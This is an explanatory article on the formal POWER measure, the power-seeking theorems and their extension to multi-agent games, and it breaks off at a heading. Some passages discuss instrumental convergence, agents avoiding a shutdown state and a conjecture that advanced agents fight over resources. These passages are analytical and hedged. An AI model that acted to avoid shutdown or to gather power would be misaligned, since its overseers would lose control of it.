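# Power in games with several agents: extending POWER and the power-seeking theorems

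## What do POWER and the power-seeking theorems say about a single agent?

POWER is a formal measure of how well an agent in a given situation could pursue many different goals. It belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the measure and proved several of the results that other researchers call power-seeking theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that in certain environments, the best course of action for most goals keeps options open. They concern one agent in an environment with fixed rules. Since 2021, researchers have tried to extend the measure to games, where what an agent can attain also depends on what other agents do.

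The theorems grew out of an older, informal argument. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Critics, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, replied that this worry wrongly attributes human drives to machines. Turner and his co-authors asked which actions are optimal across a range of possible goals, a question that can be answered mathematically without assumptions about psychology.

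### Agents, goals and optimal value

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one agent that moves among a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and a fixed rule, which may involve chance, determines the next state from the current state and action alone. A policy specifies an action for every state. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the MDP is a simplified case in which the agent observes the whole state of the world, whereas in more general models it sees only part of it.

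A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, an agent whose goal is to be in state B gets a high reward at B. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away.

The value of a policy from state s is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, including the reward at s. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. For an agent that stays forever in a state with reward r, the sum is r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ), or 10r when γ = 0.9.

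### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. V*(s) measures how well the agent can do by one goal. Its average over a distribution of reward functions therefore measures how well the agent can do by many. They then correct this average in two places:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward at the current state, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

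The agent is already in s, so it collects R(s) whatever it does next. A measure of control over the future should therefore leave that reward out. Subtracting it gives V*(s) − R(s), the discounted value of everything from the next step onward.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards. As γ approaches 1, the discounted sum of future rewards grows without limit. Multiplying by (1 − γ) turns the sum into a weighted average reward per step, and dividing by γ cancels the one-step delay before the future begins. If every future reward equals r, then V*(s) − R(s) is γr/(1 − γ), and the formula returns exactly r. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER also lies between 0 and 1. It cannot exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any other state in one step and can stay in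 whichever state it chooses.

POWER always depends on the distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only one goal, which gives reward 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, then the shutdown state has the highest POWER. A claim that a state is powerful is therefore incomplete unless the distribution is specified, and much of the work in the theorems is aimed at removing this dependence.

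### Left or Right

Consider an agent at a start state with two actions. Left leads to a terminal state A, where the agent stays forever. Right leads to a fork, where the agent can go to terminal state B or C. The rewards at A, B and C are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

At A, the agent receives A's reward forever, so POWER there is the average of one uniform draw, 1/2. At the fork, the agent goes to whichever of B and C has the higher reward, so POWER there is the average of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so this average is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Both values hold at every discount rate, and the fork's own reward has no effect because the formula subtracts it.

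Turner and colleagues say that an action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Right seeks more POWER than Left. The start state has a POWER close to 3/4 when γ is close to 1, since all three terminals are still open and 3/4 is the average of the best of three draws. Both moves reduce POWER, but Right reduces it less.

Whether Right is also the better action is a separate question from POWER, and we can settle it by counting goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do this for a moment in the video game Pac-Man, where A is being killed by a nearby ghost, B is a cherry and C is an apple. Three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

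| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six make Right optimal. This fraction matches the earlier two thirds only by coincidence, because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If the rewards were the squares of uniform draws, POWER would be 1/3 at A and 1/2 at the fork, but Right would still be optimal in four of the six.

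The count assumes a patient agent. B and C are one step further away than A, so an impatient agent may choose A even when B or C has a higher reward. If the fork carries no reward, an agent that gets 5 at A and 10 at B compares 5 with 10γ, and goes Right only if γ is above one half. Below that, only two of the six assignments favour Right.

### What the theorems establish

The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes Left optimal for a patient agent, exchanging the rewards at A and B makes B the best terminal, so Right becomes optimal. Different reward functions stay different after the exchange, so each one that favours Left has its own partner that favours Right. At least as many reward functions therefore favour Right as favour Left. This argument doesn't depend on the specific rewards 10, 5 and 0.

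Turner and colleagues generalise the swap from single terminals to whole sets of options. An option is a record of how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state. One set of options "contains a copy" of another if someone can relabel the states, by exchanging pairs of them, so that the smaller set becomes part of the larger. They prove several results for environments with this symmetry.

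At every discount rate, a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals. An action that leads to the larger set of options is also optimal for most goals at every discount rate, provided the agent cannot reach either set by another route. In the limiting case γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters, and the theorems need much less symmetry because it is enough to compare the final states the agent can reach. Agents that maximize average reward tend to end up in the larger set of final states.

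The Left/Right example falls under the results for γ = 1 because the right side has an extra step, so it doesn't contain an exact copy of the left. If an empty corridor were added between the start and A, both routes would take two steps and the copy would be exact. Right would then be optimal for most goals, however impatient the agent is.

Shutdown has drawn more attention than any other application. Modellers usually represent it as a terminal state from which nothing else is reachable, like A. If the agent can reach several other lasting states by avoiding shutdown, avoiding it maximizes long-run average reward for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, "most" is taken over all reward functions on the game's states, the majority of which look nothing like the usual score.

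"Most" has a technical meaning here, weaker than the everyday one. Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all reward functions produced by rearranging its values among the states. A claim holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough. When the larger set has a real extra option, the opposite claim, with the two sets exchanged, is provably false.

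The theorems also count every member of an orbit equally, so "most" describes a share of relabellings, not the probability that a designer will pick a particular goal. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the goals of real systems are not a random draw from an orbit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same point to object to treating the theorems as evidence about AI risk.

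Even with the symmetry in place, an action that leads to higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with three final states. One action leads to a state from which all three are reachable, with a POWER of 3/4. The other leads to a state from which only two of them are reachable, with a POWER of 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and γ at 1, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because the high-POWER state is a detour for any goal whose best final state can be reached through either action.

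The theorems classify actions by where they lead and count the goals for which those actions are optimal, so "seeking" does not refer to a motive. An agent with reward 10 at B goes Right because B is on the right. It need not value having a choice, represent its own POWER or want to accumulate it. Turner and colleagues add that their results do not mathematically prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

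### Agents that are not optimal

Few real agents are optimal, and the 2022 paper drops that requirement. Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision-maker as any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. Such a procedure is retargetable from A to the set {B, C} if some permutation of the parameter reverses its preference whenever it favours A. They prove that a retargetable procedure favours the larger set for most parameters, in the sense of "most" explained above. If there are n suitable permutations, and they all lead to different parameters, the ratio is at least n to one. The Left/Right example has two such permutations, exchanging A with B and exchanging A with C, which explains the four-to-two split in the table.

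The condition also covers some procedures that don't seek the best outcome. An agent that always heads for the *worst* outcome goes Right in four of the six cases, because the 0 is at B or C in those four. A procedure that picks a terminal at random goes Right with probability 2/3, whatever its parameter is. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

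Turner and Tadepalli also consider a larger case, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so a planner that maximises reward over the final screen leaves the room for the great majority of reward permutations. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly ever to find its way out, so no change of reward can retarget it to the other rooms. From this contrast they conjecture, explicitly as speculation, that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. They also warn that the reward used in training need not become the trained agent's goal.

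### Terms from game theory

These results leave out other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they add that nobody yet understands formally if, when or why this happens. If a second agent could block the way to B or C, the counting argument in the Left/Right example might no longer hold. Researchers use the vocabulary of game theory for such cases, and a game with two players and two choices each is enough to introduce it. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

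| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A strategy is a player's plan, which may be random, such as tossing a coin. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. For example, the profile "player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects" has payoffs 0 and 3.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given what the others do. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is therefore player 1's best response in both cases, and the same is true for player 2.

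A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Both would be better off if both cooperated, so an equilibrium can be worse for every player than another profile.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same number in every cell. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum. The prisoner's dilemma is not constant-sum, since its cells add up to 4, 3, 3 and 2. For an example of a constant-sum game, suppose each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 if the coins match while player 2 gets 1 if they differ. The payoffs always add up to 1, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, and each expects 1/2. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) states that in two-player constant-sum games, every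 Nash equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, which is the most that player can guarantee against any opponent.

In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same reward. Suppose two players each show a coin, and both get 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Their interests coincide, but neither can tell from the payoffs alone which side to show, because both showing heads is an equilibrium and so is both showing tails. Player 1's highest attainable expected reward is 1 if player 2 reliably shows heads, and 1/2 if player 2 tosses the coin.

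## How can POWER be defined when the outcome also depends on what others do?

In an MDP, the state and the reward function determine the best value an agent can attain, because the environment follows the same rules whatever the agent plans. In a game, that value also depends on what the other players do. In the coin game where both players want a match, for example, player 1's best attainable reward depends on whether player 2 reliably shows heads or tosses the coin. A definition of POWER for games must therefore specify what the other players do while one player pursues each goal.

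Researchers have considered several assumptions about the other players. These players may help, obstruct, follow a given strategy profile or play an equilibrium, or one side may adapt while the other does not. A game of Chicken shows how much POWER depends on the assumption. Two drivers race towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

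| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are illustrative. Player 1's only goal is to make the first number as high as possible, and the game lasts one round, so we don't need to average over goals or discount later rewards. Player 1's POWER is therefore the best value it can attain, and any differences in it come from the assumption about player 2.

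### Help and obstruction

If player 2 does whatever suits player 1, then player 2 swerves and player 1 goes straight and gets 4. No assumption about player 2 can give player 1 more, so this best case is an upper limit. It is a poor measure of one player's power because it assumes that everyone acts to serve that player's goal. Two players with the same distribution of goals would always have the same POWER in the same situation, even if one was a prisoner and the other was the guard.

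At the other extreme, player 2 does whatever hurts player 1 most. Player 1 gets at least 1 by swerving and may get 0 by going straight. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a driver who swerves with probability p gets only p on average against one who goes straight. So the most player 1 can guarantee is 1. Turner began with this idea when he tried to extend POWER to games, taking power to be the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, whatever one's goal. He then decided that this was not quite right and dropped it.

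Logicians study such guarantees without any payoffs. Chen and Ju's *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026) describes the usual notion, alpha power, as the collection of sets of states into which a group of agents can force the outcome. In Chicken, player 1 can force the outcome into {(3, 3), (1, 4)} by swerving or into {(4, 1), (0, 0)} by going straight. A player who can force the outcome into a set can also force it into any larger set that contains it, so alpha power includes those larger sets too. This makes it unclear whether two sets belong to the same action or to different ones. Chen and Ju instead use actual power, which contains one set for each joint action. The guaranteed value is the same either way, because enlarging a set can't improve its worst outcome.

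*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a game between a human and an oracle that sends messages, and defines the human's power as a set of game values, one for each utility function. The value of a game is normally the most a player can guarantee against an opponent with opposed interests. One situation gives the human at least as much power as another only if its value is at least as high for every utility function. This definition may therefore not rank a rich person who can't leave the house against a poor person who can travel, since each has an advantage the other lacks. POWER ranks every pair of situations, but someone has to choose the distribution of goals.

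A player's guarantee is also the worst case over what the other players might do, even when they share the player's goal. In the coin game where both players want a match, player 1 can guarantee only 1/2, by tossing the coin. The guarantee would be the same if player 2 wanted the coins to differ.

### A given strategy profile

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos eventually settled on a definition that takes the other players' strategies as given. They state it for Bayesian games, in which each player has a private goal, and use it to prove a theorem about constant-sum games. Turner reasoned by analogy with the single-agent case. A player's situation in a game played only once is what everyone else is going to do, just as an agent's situation in an MDP is the current state.

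Suppose player 2 swerves with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q from going straight, so the best attainable value is the larger of the two. This value is 1 if player 2 never swerves, 2 if q is 1/2, 3 if q is 3/4, and 4 if player 2 always swerves. It therefore ranges from the guarantee to the best case, depending on how player 2 behaves.

When the other players' strategies are fixed, they become part of the environment, and player 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The advantage is that a best value always exists and is unique. But we have to specify those strategies. That is easy if the other players have a track record or run a known program, and otherwise it requires a theory of how they will behave.

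"Given" also means that the others do not react when player 1's goal changes. Suppose player 2 always shows heads, and player 1 is equally likely to want the coins to match or to differ. Player 1 can get 1 under either goal, so POWER is 1. An opponent who knew the goal and wanted to obstruct it would toss the coin, lowering the value to 1/2 under both goals.

The definition also measures what each player could achieve alone, which the players may not all be able to achieve at once. If both drivers in Chicken intend to swerve, each could get 4 by going straight, so both have a POWER of 4. But no outcome gives both drivers 4, and if both go straight, they crash.

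Finding a best response can also require knowledge that a real player doesn't have. A chess program that always plays the same move in a given position may well lose to some particular sequence of moves. If it does, a beginner playing against it has the highest possible POWER for the goal of winning, even if the beginner doesn't know the sequence.

### Equilibrium play

An obvious way to supply the missing strategies is to assume a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has three. In one, player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, so player 1 gets 4. In another, the roles are reversed and player 1 gets 1. In the third, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve, and each expects the average of 3, 1, 4 and 0, which is 2.

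The state, the goal and the rules are the same in all three cases, so an equilibrium-based POWER is undetermined. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, who have run experiments on the POWER of a human and an AI, rejected the definition for this reason. The single-agent formula uses the optimal value, and a game with several equilibria has no single value to use in its place.

How much this matters depends on the game. It doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because there is only one equilibrium. In two-player constant-sum games, the two definitions coincide because every equilibrium gives each player the value that player can guarantee. The difficulty is worst where the players' interests partly agree, as in Chicken or in the coin game where both want a match.

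A modeller can also assign a probability to each equilibrium, as Görlach and Motz (2024) do in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* to extend their measure of influence to games with several equilibria. If the three equilibria of Chicken are equally likely, player 1's value is 7/3. This removes the ambiguity, but the result now depends on these probabilities as well as on the distribution of goals, and nothing in the payoffs implies that a coin-tossing equilibrium is as likely as one where a particular driver gives way. The modeller also has to choose probabilities for every goal in the distribution, because POWER needs an equilibrium for each one.

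### Only one side adapts

Harris and Suo instead have the human learn a policy first, in a world without an optimised AI, and then have the AI learn a best response to that fixed policy. Each step is a single-agent problem, so the result is unique except when equally good policies tie. They intend the procedure for cases where an AI learns much faster than a human, and concede that it is not very informative about two roughly equal opponents. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a similar order, since their AI estimates how each human behaves before it chooses its own policy.

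In Chicken, the answer depends on where the frozen habit comes from. Suppose player 1 learned to drive among people who swerved 51% of the time. Going straight then had a slightly higher expected payoff than swerving, 2.04 against 2.02. When player 2 arrives and adapts to this habit by swerving, player 1 gets 4. If those people had swerved only 49% of the time, player 1 would have learned to swerve, player 2 would go straight, and player 1 would get 1.

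The player who adapts doesn't necessarily do better. In Chicken, player 2 gets 4 against a driver who habitually swerves, but only 1 against a driver who habitually goes straight. Adapting guarantees player 2 the best response to the other driver's habit, but every response to a driver who habitually goes straight has a low payoff.

### When fewer options are better

Suppose player 1 tears off their steering wheel and throws it out of the window where player 2 can see it. Player 1 can now only go straight. Player 2 gets 0 from going straight and 1 from swerving, so player 2 swerves and player 1 gets 4.

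| Assumption about player 2 | Value for player 1 with both options | Value for player 1 without the option to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Helps player 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Obstructs player 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin regardless | 2 | 2 |
| Goes straight regardless | 1 | 0 |
| Plays an equilibrium | 4, 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Adapts to player 1's habit | 4 or 1 | 4 |

Losing the option to swerve raises player 1's value only if player 2 reacts to the loss. If player 2 has already decided to go straight, player 1 crashes instead of swerving for a payoff of 1.

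This can't happen to a lone agent. Let u(x) be the value of option x for some goal, and let B be a set of options that contains all of A and perhaps more. The proof takes two lines:

The best option in A is also in B and has the same value there, so the maximum of u over B is at least the maximum of u over A.

In an MDP, adding an action leaves every old policy available and doesn't change what any of them earns, so the optimal value can't fall for any goal, and neither can the average over goals. The same holds in a game if the other players' strategies don't depend on which policies are available to the agent. If they do, a new action can change what an old policy earns. Going straight is worth 4 to a driver who has no steering wheel, but may be worth 0 to a driver who could still swerve, because the other driver may then go straight too.

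In the simplest definition of power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent has at least as much power at one point as at another if every lottery over outcomes that it could bring about at the second is also available at the first. The paper shows, under a regularity assumption, that an agent with randomly generated goals is more than 50% likely to choose a path that makes a strictly larger set of lotteries available. The argument depends on each lottery staying the same when others are added to the set, but in Chicken the lottery from going straight can change.

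The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by binding himself. Görlach and Motz give a more intricate example, in which three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 must agree on a point between 0 and 1. Player 1 first makes an offer to player 2. If player 2 refuses, players 2 and 3 bargain by alternating offers, and if everyone is very patient they settle at 0.75, halfway between their ideal points. Player 2 will therefore accept any offer from player 1 that is within 0.25 of 0.5. Player 1 offers 0.25, and player 2 accepts.

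Player 3, who wants 1, therefore gets 0.25. If player 3 could commit to accepting whatever player 2 proposed, player 2 could count on getting 0.5 in the later round and would refuse anything else now. The outcome would then be 0.5, so being able to bargain leaves player 3 worse off.

The definitions above can capture some of these advantages if the model includes time. Tearing off the wheel can be a move from a state in which player 1 can steer to one in which player 1 can't. A single given strategy for player 2 can then specify "toss a coin" in the first state and "swerve" in the second. Player 1's value is 2 in the first state and 4 in the second, so POWER computed against this strategy is higher after the wheel is gone.

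A player can also gain an advantage before anyone has moved. If player 2 is convinced in advance that player 1 will tear off the wheel, player 2 may swerve at once, without player 1 having to do it. Turner describes this as coming first in "logical time", the order in which reasoners settle their decisions, which can differ from the order in which they act. Some ways of making decisions might be especially good at coming first, which would give them a kind of power over other reasoners. He finds the problem intriguing but considers it outside the scope of the formalism, which he and Stavrianos built to study competition for resources.

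### Agents that do not find the best policy

The beginner at the chessboard has a counterpart in the single-agent theory. There is some policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by replacing the optimal policy with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy. Informally, it is the best policy the agent knows about. For γ below 1, their definition amounts to

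POWER_pol(s) = (1 − γ) × E[V_pol(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V_pol(s′) is the value of following the known policy from there, and E averages over the goals, the agent's choice of action and any randomness in the environment. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Their example is an environment with 10^(10^10) actions. From the start state, half of the actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half lead to one terminal state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn how to reach every state except the third and fourth terminal states, which it will almost certainly never find.

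With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ at 1, the agent's POWER at the start state grows as it learns, even though the environment stays the same. An agent that knows nothing acts at random and has a POWER of 1/2. Once it can reach three terminals, it gets the best of three draws, which is 3/4 on average. With full knowledge, it gets the best of five, which averages 5/6.

Learning can also reverse the ranking of states by POWER. An optimal agent has a POWER of 3/4 in the right state, where it can choose among three terminals, and 2/3 in the left state, where it can choose between two. The agent that hasn't found the two rare actions has 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right, so it seeks POWER, in this sense, by going left.

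In a game, one can use pol for the player whose POWER is being measured and assume a strategy for everyone else. A driver who has only learned to swerve then has a value of 3 against another driver who swerves, although 4 is attainable. Harris and Suo's definition for the human works this way, because it evaluates the policy that the human learned before the AI arrived. But pol only describes the player's own limits, so the others' behaviour still has to come from one of the assumptions above.

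### Measures of influence

POWER also does not measure how much of the outcome the player causes. An agent in terminal state A of the Left/Right example has no choices left, but its POWER is still 1/2. Some measures for games isolate the player's influence instead.

In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos proposes a measure called IMPACT, which he describes as his own unreviewed work. He fixes the strategies of all players, including any random choices, and represents the game as a network in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The IMPACT of a variable is roughly how much the expected outcome changes when one learns its value, if one already knows the earlier variables it depends on.

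Three small games show how IMPACT works. If several players toss fair coins and the outcome is the number of heads, each coin has IMPACT because the expected total is 1 higher if it lands heads than if it lands tails. If the players win only when the number of heads is odd, no single coin has IMPACT, because the chance of winning is 1/2 whichever side it shows. In the third game, a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Winning correlates perfectly with shouting "heads", but the IMPACT belongs to the referee's coin because the coin completely determines the shouts.

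Stavrianos proves that the variances of all the IMPACTs can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome, a result he calls IMPACT-scarcity. In the heads-counting game the two are equal, since each coin contributes 1/4. In the odd-heads game the coins jointly determine the outcome, which has a variance of 1/4, but their IMPACTs add up to zero. Measuring one variable at a time can't detect this joint influence.

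IMPACT and POWER differ in the coin-tossing equilibrium of Chicken. Player 1 expects 2 from either swerving or going straight, so player 1's action has no IMPACT on player 1's own payoff, but player 1's best attainable value is still 2. The action does affect player 2, who expects 3.5 if player 1 swerves and 0.5 otherwise. In any Nash equilibrium, a player's own action has zero IMPACT on that player's reward, because every action the player uses must have the same expected reward. Zero IMPACT does not guarantee an equilibrium, however. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that always won and nobody played it, all the actions in use would still do equally well, but the players would not be in equilibrium.

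The idea that IMPACT is a change in POWER is still a conjecture. Turner suggested a link to the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides a group's gains according to what each member contributes. Stavrianos thinks the two are probably analogous but has not worked out the relationship.

Görlach and Motz measure a player's influence by changing that player's preferences. If the outcome stays the same whatever the player wants, the player has no bargaining power, however good the outcome may be. In their example, two players share a cake. Player 1 gets the whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise player 2 proposes a division, and if player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. In equilibrium player 2 proposes to keep everything and player 1 accepts, so player 1 gets 0.9 of the cake on average. The outcome would be the same if player 1 wanted player 2 to have the whole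 cake, so player 1's bargaining power is 0.

For two players, the formula for player 1 is

bargaining power = (v(actual) − v(swapped)) / (v(both like 1) − v(both like 2))

Each v is player 1's payoff from an equilibrium outcome, measured by player 1's real preferences. In "swapped", player 1 acts on player 2's preferences. The denominator compares the outcome when both act on player 1's preferences with the outcome when both act on player 2's. It shows how much the swap would matter if player 1 had as much control as the rules allow. With more than two players, the measure replaces player 1's preferences with those of every other player in turn and averages the results. Görlach and Motz prove that this is the only function that satisfies five axioms. One axiom assigns 0 to a player whose preferences never affect the outcome, and another assigns 1 to a player who always gets the outcome that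 would arise if everyone shared that player's preferences.

Applied to Chicken, the formula has the same ambiguity as POWER. If both drivers cared only about player 1's payoff, player 2 would swerve and player 1 would get 4. If both cared only about player 2's payoff, player 1 would swerve and get 1. With two players, the "swapped" case is the same as "both like 2", so bargaining power is (v(actual) − 1)/3, which equals 1, 0 and 1/3 in the three equilibria.

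Bargaining power can also be negative. In the game with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1, player 3 would do better by acting on player 2's preferences than on its own, and no better or worse by acting on player 1's. Player 3 therefore has a bargaining power of −0.25, while each of the other two has 0.5. POWER does not similarly indicate when being able to pursue a goal leaves a player worse off.

The swap replaces a player's preferences with another player's because a small shift can miss real influence. Suppose player 1 wants 1, player 2 wants 2, and the status quo is 2.5. Player 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and player 2 accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so player 1 offers 1.5. Player 1 would still offer 1.5 if their ideal point moved slightly, so an older measure based on small shifts assigns player 1 zero power. The full swap assigns each player a power of 0.5.

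This measure of bargaining power is defined for the players' actual preferences. Görlach and Motz also average it over a distribution of preferences, which is useful for designing an institution before its members are known. For weighted voting, suitable distributions reproduce the Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf indices, two standard measures of a voter's power. POWER uses a similar average, but Görlach and Motz's covers every player's preferences and measures influence instead of success. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) extends the measure to one player's capacity to favour or harm another.

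Some theorists object to including preferences in a definition of power. Braham and Holler argued in 2005 that power is an ability to affect outcomes, so it should be possible to determine it from the rules of the game without knowing what the players want. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) responds by varying an agent's own preferences while holding everyone else's constant. In a vote between two alternatives, an agent can then bring about either result if its vote is decisive, but only one if it isn't. Power defined this way depends on the others' preferences but not on the agent's own. POWER similarly averages over the player's own goal, but it still depends on the others' goals when their behaviour is taken from an equilibrium or a prediction.

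## In a zero-sum game, must one player's gain in POWER be another's loss?

In a zero-sum game, the players' POWERs add up to zero if the players are in equilibrium and to more than zero if they are not. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), which Stavrianos and Turner posted on the forum LessWrong, proves this theorem. Turner didn't believe it when Stavrianos first proposed it, because he expected the POWERs to cancel out as the rewards do. They wanted to formalise part of Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, the idea that most agents will fight over resources once they are advanced enough.

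### POWER in a Bayesian game

Game theorists call a player's private information in a Bayesian game its type, and here the type is the player's goal. The game has three steps:

1. Chance draws a type for every player. Everyone knows in advance how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only its own type.
2. All players choose their actions at the same time.
3. Player i receives the reward r_i(t_i, a), which depends on its own type t_i and on the list a of everyone's actions.

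A strategy now has to specify what a player does for every type they might have. The symbol σ stands for the whole strategy profile, and σ_−i for the strategies of every player except i.

When player i chooses an action, it knows its own goal but not the other players' goals or actions. Stavrianos and Turner therefore write f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) for the reward that player i, with type t_i, can expect from action a_i. This is an average over the types the other players may have, given t_i, and over any random choices in their strategies σ_−i.

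For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. Chance decides which of them wants the coins to match, and the other then wants them to differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Each player can work out the other's goal from its own. If player 2 shows heads when it wants a difference and tails when it wants a match, player 1 can predict player 2's coin and choose the reply that earns 1. If chance drew the two goals independently, player 1 could not infer player 2's goal from its own, and either reply would be worth 0 on average.

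POWER is then the average, over player i's possible goals, of the best expected reward:

POWER(i, σ) = E[ max f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) ]

The maximum is over player i's actions, and E averages over its types. The game lasts one round, so the formula has no discount rate and no current reward to subtract. Player i chooses before seeing what the others do. If player 1's opponent chooses by tossing a coin, player 1's POWER is 0, although it would get 1 every time if it could see the result first.

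### The theorem and its proof

In a constant-sum Bayesian game, the players' rewards add up to the same total c for every combination of types and actions. The theorem states that the players' POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c if and only if the strategy profile σ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response for every type the player might have.

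In the proof below, Σ adds over all players.

Σ POWER(i, σ) = Σ E[ max f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) ]  (line 1)

≥ Σ E[ f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) ], where σ_i now chooses a_i  (line 2)

= Σ E[ r_i(t_i, a) ]  (line 3)

= E[ Σ r_i(t_i, a) ]  (line 4)

= E[ c ] = c  (line 5)

Line 1 is the definition of POWER. Line 2 replaces the best action with whatever action the player's own strategy selects, which can't increase the total because an average can't exceed the maximum. Line 3 substitutes the definition of f_i, which turns each term into the reward player i expects when everyone follows σ. Line 4 adds up the rewards before averaging instead of afterwards, which doesn't change the expected value. Line 5 holds because the rewards in a constant-sum game always add up to c, so their average is c.

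Only line 2 contains an inequality. It becomes an equality exactly when every player uses only the best available actions for every type that can occur, which is the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

### The excess over c is the total regret

The inequality in line 2 also has an exact size. Player i's regret is what it could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are, so it equals POWER(i, σ) minus the reward that player i actually expects. The expected rewards add up to c. Therefore

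Σ POWER(i, σ) = c + Σ regret_i

Stavrianos explains the excess as double-counting. When one player makes a mistake, that player could correct it and the others could exploit it, so the same reward counts towards more than one player's POWER. In his example, two beginners play chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black. If each beginner's strategy would lose to a perfect reply, both players have a POWER of 1, although only one of them can win.

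Researchers who compute equilibria already use the sum of the regrets to measure how far a profile is from equilibrium. *RSD-Poker* (2026), which calls the sum NashConv, notes that in a two-player zero-sum game it equals the sum of the players' best-response values, because their actual values cancel out. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for zero-sum games in which each player has a single known goal. Wang and colleagues presented this work at a conference in 2020, before Stavrianos and Turner's 2021 post, which adds the average over goals and the link to POWER. Wang and colleagues' algorithm adjusts all the strategies step by step to minimize the sum, so in a zero-sum game it looks for an equilibrium by reducing the players' total POWER.

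### Matching pennies

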